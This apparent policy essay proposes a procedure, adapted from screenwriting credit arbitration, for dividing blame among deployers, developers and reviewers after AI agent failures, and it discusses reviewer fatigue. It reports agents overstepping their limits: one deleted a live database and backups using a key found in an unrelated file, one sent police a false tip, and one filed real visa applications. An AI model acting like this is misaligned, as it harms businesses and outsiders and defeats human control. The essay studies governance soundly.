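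Workers may also have good reasons to hide how much an agent contributed. Ye describes interviews with managers, editors and journalists in Chinese newsrooms, where people commonly used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but were reluctant to tell their colleagues. They feared seeming lazy or careless about their editing. The interviews are better evidence of that fear than of actual losses, but the fear is reasonable. In an experiment by Formosa and colleagues, participants gave novelists less credit the more help they had received. A company that wants an honest account of an agent's role after an accident has to avoid punishing people who disclose that role when all goes well.

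### When is a sign-off fair?

It is fair to blame somebody for approving a harmful plan only if they had a real chance to discover the harm and prevent it. This requires five things, and a company can test for each of them before anything goes wrong:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | When reviewers have refused a plan, did the agent stop? |
| Time | How long does a proper check take, and how long do reviewers get? |
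| Information | Does the approval screen show which data will change, and whether anyone can undo it? |
| Competence | How many deliberately planted errors do reviewers catch? |
| No penalty for stopping | Do people who refuse plans miss targets or get worse appraisals? |

Authority does little good if the reviewer never sees the dangerous action. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access key, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. The founder had given it the task, so under Bain's rule he would be accountable for the deletion.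 That may be fair, because he was also the head of the company and could have restricted the agent's access, but it would not be fair to hold an employee accountable for the deletion if they had only approved the routine task.

The time a reviewer needs depends on both the number and length of the requests. *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026), a summary of an article by Marek Kowalkiewicz, describes "approval fatigue", in which people just approve after about twenty requests. Neely suggests sending fewer requests, keeping a short list of actions that nobody may approve automatically, and having a different system make a second check. A lack of time excuses the retailer's engineer for not reading all 400 changes, but not necessarily for failing to ask the agent which tables it would touch.

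Competence is the condition companies are most likely to take for granted. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers gradually reduced the AI's reliability from 90 per cent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to 58. Only six physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so completely, but the task was within the physicians' own profession.

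Some of the physicians had to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's, but this didn't improve their performance. When the AI was always wrong, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Onlookers in the radiology experiment were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's warning. A procedure can therefore make a reviewer look more careful without improving the decision, which is a good reason to measure what reviewers catch instead of relying on the procedure.

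The retailer could do this by inserting 20 harmful plans into a month's requests, using a copy of the database so that nothing is lost. If its engineers stop only three, their approval offers little protection. If they stop 18 when given an hour for each plan, they know how to do the job but the retailer hasn't been giving them enough time. The test would also show whether the approval screen gives them what they need. It would show little about penalties for refusing plans, because people may behave differently when a refusal would delay a real project. To learn about penalties, the retailer would have to compare what happened to engineers who refused plans with what happened to those who approved nearly everything.

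Whether the engineer who approved the deletion should answer for it depends on facts missing from the approval record. Suppose the screen displayed a one-line summary that didn't mention live records, the retailer expected a decision within ten minutes, and a colleague who had stopped a similar job was criticised for missing a deadline. The engineer had the formal authority to refuse and probably knew enough about databases to judge the plan, but lacked the time and information to do so and had reason to fear refusing. The retailer could still ask the engineer to explain what happened, but it would be unfair to blame the engineer for missing the live records. The fault would lie mainly with whoever designed the approval process.

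Now suppose the screen listed the live tables, the engineer had the whole afternoon, and managers had thanked the colleague for stopping the earlier job. The engineer would be at fault for approving the plan within minutes. The operations manager would still be at fault for leaving the access open, because one person's sign-off, even under fair conditions, doesn't excuse anyone else.

The engineer isn't the right person to answer for the agent as a whole in either version, because the engineer can refuse a plan but can't withdraw the agent's access, hire more reviewers or make the developer add a confirmation step. The retailer should name a manager who can do these things and judge that manager by whether he or she took reasonable steps to prevent the harm, as British regulators judge senior bankers. If no single manager has all those powers, the retailer should give them to one or put more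 than one name on the register.

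## How could a credit procedure be adapted to assign blame?

Nobody seems to have published a procedure that divides blame for an AI agent's work the way the Writers Guild divides credit for a film. The procedure proposed below draws mainly on the Guild's rules and the journals' contributor statements, and there is no sign that any company has tried it. Imteyaz and colleagues evidently also consider the question open, since they invited governance proposals and "institutional experiments" to their 2026 workshop.

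### Existing schemes

The collective-centered creation framework, first proposed in 2023 and later refined, is a method for dividing credit for pictures, text and code that people make with generative AI. It assumes that such work usually has no single creator, since the user, the AI system, its developers and the people who made its training data may all have contributed. A contribution counts for more if the result would have been different without it, if the contributor could steer the result precisely, or if the contribution was original or took a lot of effort. Setting the goal and working without detailed guidance also earn more credit. Indirect contributions count for less.

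Someone who types "cat on a mat" and picks one of the resulting pictures has a weaker claim to credit than the image generator. An artist who starts from her own sketch and revises her prompts until the picture matches her plan has a strong claim. Developers are rarely creators of a particular picture, but they are responsible for the system's general tendencies, such as a tendency to produce offensive images.

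Some of these criteria would also work for blame, since a panel has to know what difference each party made and how much control it had. But discounting indirect contributions would be a mistake, because it would favor the operations manager, who may have granted access months before the deletion, over the engineer, whose approval came immediately before it. Effort is also a poor measure of blame, because being careless takes no effort. The framework has no threshold for counting as a creator and produces no percentages, so a panel couldn't settle a dispute with it alone.

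*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) comes closer to a scheme for blame. It defines a "responsibility tensor", a three-way table in which each party has a score from 0 to 1 for each harm and each kind of responsibility. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes how to assign liability by cause or by role. The role-based method uses a common management chart that lists who does a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Either scheme would help a panel organise its findings, but people will disagree about the scores and roles, and somebody has to settle the disagreement.

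### Before the agent starts

The retailer and the developer would agree in their contract to use the procedure and choose an outside body to run it. The retailer would then record who was responsible for each important decision. For the deletion of old customer records, the list might be:

| Decision | Who makes it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Which records are "old" | Engineer | The cut-off date |
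| What the agent can reach | Operations manager | The permissions and when they expire |
| When the agent must stop and ask | Developer | The safeguards and the tests of them |
| How long reviewers get | Engineering manager | The number of plans and the expected pace |
| Whether the plan goes ahead | Engineer | What the screen displayed and for how long |
| Who answers for the whole job | Head of technology | The power to stop the agent and change its access |

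This differs from a contributor statement, which lists what people did. Much of the fault in the database case lies in what nobody did, such as withdrawing the access or adding a confirmation step. A panel can identify an omission only if someone was already responsible for the task.

Similar ideas have appeared in software engineering and science. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) suggests assigning separate responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and putting it into use. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends that papers specify the model's version, instructions and settings, and which person must verify each AI contribution. The contributor statement in *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) already does something like this. It records that the first author read, ran and corrected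 the scripts an AI had helped to write, and it makes each author responsible for the parts their roles describe.

The head of technology is the guarantor and must preserve the evidence, explain the loss and get the system repaired, but doesn't take the blame for other people's mistakes.

### Tentative findings and a hearing

After the deletion, an investigator from the outside body collects the log, the permissions and the developer's test results, and interviews the people involved. The investigator then sends everyone a notice of tentative findings on what each party did and how that compared with its recorded role. The parties have the Guild's usual minimum of 12 business days to object.

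Under the Guild's rules, a writer who stays silent accepts the proposed credit. An employee who stays silent may be afraid of the employer, so any finding against an individual should go to the arbiters automatically. Writers can also settle credit among themselves, but the parties shouldn't be able to settle fault that way, because the retailer and the developer have a business relationship to protect and might find it convenient to agree that the engineer was careless.

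A committee of three then holds a hearing on disputed evidence. It decides whether the log is complete, whether anyone has altered it and what the engineer saw before approving the plan. It takes testimony, as the Guild's committee does. The Guild's arbiters consider only the written material, but here the arbiters also consider the testimony, because a manager may tell an engineer to hurry without putting it in writing. Writers in a Guild arbitration can't see one another's statements, but a person accused of carelessness has to be able to read and answer the others' statements.

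In this version of the example, the committee finds that the manager granted the access for a one-day migration and forgot to withdraw it. The screen listed the live tables. The engineer had the whole afternoon to read the plan but approved it within minutes. The developer had considered a confirmation step and left it out to make the agent faster.

### The arbiters' decision

Three arbiters read the evidence separately. One might be a database administrator, another a professional tester of AI agents, and the third someone who has worked as a reviewer. They know the parties only as Company A, Company B and Person C. Anonymity gives some protection against the tendency that Jin and colleagues found in science, where the least eminent people lose most when nobody knows who made the mistake. The protection is imperfect because an arbiter may recognise a well-known agent from its log, and nobody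 can hide that C is an employee.

The Guild also keeps the arbiters' names from the writers. This secrecy is harder to defend when somebody's job is at stake, because the accused may reasonably want to know whether an arbiter works for a competitor. As a compromise, the parties could strike names from the list beforehand, and the appeal board could know the arbiters' names and check for conflicts of interest.

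For each party, the arbiters decide what its role required, whether it fell short, and how much of the loss it would have prevented by taking due care. They then rank the parties by fault and estimate shares only if there is money to divide. If they accept the estimates behind the earlier calculation, the deployer's share is 52 per cent, the developer's 35 and the reviewer's 13. They would then name both the deployer and the developer if the threshold were 33 per cent, but only the deployer if it were 50.

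Each arbiter gives reasons in writing. For the engineer, they might read:

> Person C could see which tables would change and had time to check them, but approved the plan without checking. C did not choose the agent's permissions and had no reason to know that they should have expired.

This is more useful than "13 per cent" because the engineer can learn from it what to do differently, and the retailer can see what not to blame the engineer for.

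The parties can appeal on the Guild's four grounds, which include neglect by an arbiter and important new evidence. The Guild gives writers 24 hours to ask for an appeal, but ten business days would be more reasonable for somebody who needs advice. A person the arbiters find at fault should also be able to ask three new arbiters to review the case. This would slow the process, but an uncorrected error could end that person's career.

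### What transfers well

The Guild's reliance on dated documents works at least as well for assigning blame as for assigning credit. The role record and the log both predate the loss, so nobody could have written them with the outcome in mind. If the engineer later claims that the manager had promised to remove the access, the role record will show whose job that was.

Expert judgement is also better than counting for assigning blame. The agent made 400 changes, the engineer gave one approval and the developer left out one screen, but these counts don't measure fault. An experienced database administrator can judge whether a competent reviewer would have noticed the live tables, just as a screenwriter can judge whether a few new lines transformed a character.

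The rule that places a heavier burden on producers and directors may be the most valuable one to borrow. In an agentic workflow, the companies decide on the permissions, the pace of work and what the log contains. The retailer should therefore bear the burden of proving that its engineer had a fair chance to catch the mistake.

A panel assigning blame could also adapt the Guild's presumption that later writers know about earlier drafts. It could presume that the retailer knew what was in the developer's manual and in the retailer's own reports of earlier incidents, even if the manager never opened them. Individuals should be able to challenge this presumption, because the engineer, for example, may be able to show that nobody passed on the manual.

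### People claim credit but avoid blame

A screenwriter who wrote a scene usually has the draft and wants the arbiters to read it. With blame, the party that has the best evidence of a mistake is usually the one that made it, and so has reason to withhold it. The manager has the email about withdrawing the access, and the developer has the notes from the meeting about the confirmation step. Each will gladly produce evidence against the other, but mostly about conduct that outsiders could observe.

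Omissions from the list of parties are also harder to catch when assigning blame. A writer left off a studio's notice of credits will complain, but an executive who set the reviewers' targets will not complain if the investigator leaves them off the list of people at fault.

Workers who fear losing credit already hide their use of AI, so concealment can begin long before an accident. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment*, workers have reason to switch to private tools if managers treat logs as proof that they did less real work. They have even less reason to keep an honest record because of the asymmetry between credit and blame, which *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) describes as "losing on both sides".

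A panel could respond by assuming the facts least favourable to any company that can't produce a record it had a duty to keep, so that a missing record would be worse for the company than an embarrassing one. In the earlier calculation, the engineer's share could be anywhere from $50,000 to $183,000 if investigators were unsure how much a careful review would have saved. If they were unsure because the retailer had not saved the approval screen, they would use $50,000. Similarly, if a developer had no test results, the panel would assume that testing would have revealed the fault.

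The presumption about a missing record has to be at least as bad for the company as the worst thing the record could plausibly contain, or a guilty company will prefer to lose it. This is harsh on an honest company whose storage fails, so such a company should be able to avoid the presumption by proving independently that the loss was an accident. The presumption shouldn't apply to employees, who rarely control the logs. It also doesn't help much with conversations, which no one has a duty to record.

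Rewarding honesty could also help. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve and try out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A panel could reduce the penalty for a party that promptly reported its own mistake, but it shouldn't reduce the victim's compensation, because candour after the loss doesn't benefit the victim.

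### Victims did not sign the contract

Everyone in a Guild arbitration has accepted the procedure in advance. If the deleted records belonged to the wholesaler, however, the wholesaler would not have agreed to the procedure, and a panel chosen by the retailer and the developer could hardly require it to accept the result.

A victim might not even know that it had a claim. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes coordinating with affected parties. In the adapted procedure, the guarantor would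 have to notify victims as soon as the company discovered the harm. Victims could then see the tentative findings, submit evidence and strike arbiters from the list, without giving up their right to sue.

An even simpler approach would be to pay the victim first and let the panel divide the bill between the companies afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception in American law that would make anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable. That would protect the wholesaler if the developer couldn't pay, but it could also leave a careless freelance engineer with the whole bill.

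The panel's findings might still be useful in court. Under a 2026 Colorado law, for example, courts divide fault between developers and deployers when automated decisions lead to certain discrimination claims. A panel's reasons could help courts do this, but the person who suffered the discrimination should be free to dispute those reasons.

### Thresholds would excuse real fault

The Guild uses thresholds partly because each credit is more valuable when fewer people are named, but naming fewer people doesn't make blame fairer or more useful. In the example, the engineer had all afternoon to read a list of live tables and ignored it, yet would not be named under either threshold.

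A threshold can also hide the main point in dispute, which here is whether the engineer was careless. If the engineer had seen only a one-line summary and had been given ten minutes, the engineer would not have been at fault, and the shares would be 61 per cent for the deployer and 39 per cent for the developer. A 33 per cent threshold would still name both companies, and a 50 per cent threshold would still name only the deployer, just as they would if the engineer had been careless.

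Companies could escape blame by spreading decisions among more people. Suppose three managers accounted for the deployer's 52 per cent, with 20 per cent for leaving the access open, 17 for the pace of reviews and 15 for not requiring a second approval. If the panel listed the managers separately, none would reach 33 per cent, and only the developer would be named. Courts can avoid this by adding an employee's share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer above the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability.

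The argument for a threshold is that a long list of small faults distracts people from the large ones and may harm someone's reputation over a trivial mistake. Ranking the findings by seriousness and leaving individuals' names out of the public version would solve most of this. The panel should decide whether each party was at fault without using a threshold.

### Developers belong to no guild

Studios accept the Guild's decisions because they have signed its contract and want to hire its members. AI developers have no similar reason to obey a panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is a much smaller commitment than letting outsiders decide who was at fault,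 and how the agreement works in detail is unclear.

But developers' contracts often hold the user responsible for what an agent does. The terms of service examined in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intentions. The user owns the output and is responsible for it, however much the agent did on its own. A developer with terms like these would give up an advantage by agreeing to arbitration.

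Large customers could insist on it anyway, and a government could make it a condition of public contracts. Insurers perhaps have the best reason to insist, since they want to know which mistakes they are paying for. A small retailer that accepts standard terms would have to rely on one of these groups to change the market. If the developer refused to take part, a panel could still judge the retailer's conduct, but it would hear only one side about the developer's conduct and should say so in its reasons.

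### Who would take the agent's share?

The Guild gives an AI system's share of the credit to the writer who reworks its draft, and journals make human authors responsible for what an AI contributes. The principle in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* is that "AI may contribute, but humans remain accountable". For blame, everything depends on which humans. If the panel counted the agent as a fourth party in the database case, the earlier calculation would give it a third of the blame, and somebody else would have to take that over:

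| Who takes the agent's share | Deployer | Developer | Reviewer | Named above 33% | Named at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not counted | 52% | 35% | 13% | Deployer, developer | Deployer |
| Reviewer | 33.3% | 24% | 43% | Reviewer, deployer | Nobody |
| Deployer | 67% | 24% | 9% | Deployer | Deployer |
| Developer | 33.3% | 57% | 9% | Developer, deployer | Developer |

The second row shows the shares under the Guild's approach. The engineer's share rises from 13 to 43 per cent, the largest of the three, although the engineer's actions are the same. The panel would have created a moral crumple zone by following a rule that protects screenwriters.

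The rule gives the reviewer a strong reason to check the agent's work, but the panel can already blame a reviewer who had a fair chance to check and didn't.

Corporate law offers a better model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that it assigns liability to the firm as a single entity rather than to its employees. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue for treating an agent like an employee of the company that deploys it, so that the company can't use the agent's "autonomy" as an excuse. The panel could therefore leave the agent out when it decides who was at fault. If the panel had to assign the agent's share for financial reasons, the deployer could pay it and then try to recover the money from the developer by proving that the agent was defective.

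### Learning without assigning blame

Aviation handles the problem of concealed evidence differently. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, accident investigators work only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators gather. American pilots can also report their own unintentional violations to a programme run by NASA. The regulator will generally waive the penalty if they report within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but in separate proceedings.

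AI needs a similar separation. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is useful both to people trying to prevent the next incident and to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that expect a lawsuit will therefore write less candid reports.

Existing rules don't guarantee an independent investigation either. California officials said the intrusion at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation. GovAI calls for one after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

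The aviation model has weaknesses too. In the Uber case, the NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, which most readers would find hard to distinguish from blame. Investigators also have to publish what they learn. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes industry groups' complaints that publication delays limit safety improvements. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports similar criticism of national agencies. An AI agency that promised confidentiality but published nothing would protect companies without making anybody safer.

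Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, disagree that blame only gets in the way of learning. They accept that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but think complaints about one can help show which people and institutions failed. One of their examples is a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing 90 per cent of its denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions.

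Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system's designers or the company using it failed to explain it. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an organisation has given the system too much authority. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that the system broke a moral or safety rule, for which several parties may be responsible. In the database case, if an engineer made the second complaint, that would be a reason to examine how the retailer organises its approvals.

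Complaints are a sensible way to decide where to start looking. But the article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether complaints identify the party at fault. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed the user less merely because the story divided the AI's work between two programs. An investigator should therefore use complaints to choose questions for the inquiry, and the arbiters shouldn't treat them as evidence of fault.

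### Which harms suit which process?

The adapted credit procedure is best suited to disputes between companies that have agreed to it and have enough money at stake to justify the cost. Other harms need something else:

| Harm | Suitable process |
|---|---|
| Near miss, or an agent that exceeds its instructions without doing damage | A confidential safety investigation, with no shares of blame |
| Small loss that the company can repair | An explanation and compensation from the guarantor |
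| Large loss shared by companies under a contract | The adapted credit procedure |
| Loss to a customer or another outsider | Compensation first, then the procedure to divide the bill |
| Death, serious injury or suspected crime | A safety investigation, with separate proceedings in court |

One recent incident belongs in the first row. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Dividing blame for this would have achieved little, but other developers could learn from it to check what their agents do when a test page is missing.

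The database case belongs in the third row if the retailer lost its own records, and in the fourth if it lost the wholesaler's. Either way, the retailer also needs to find out why its approval process failed, and the engineer will speak more freely if the answers can't lead to dismissal. The retailer could hold a confidential safety interview as well as the panel's hearing. Both would use the log, but the arbiters would not see what the engineer said in the interview, so they would have to question the engineer themselves and might get a more guarded account.
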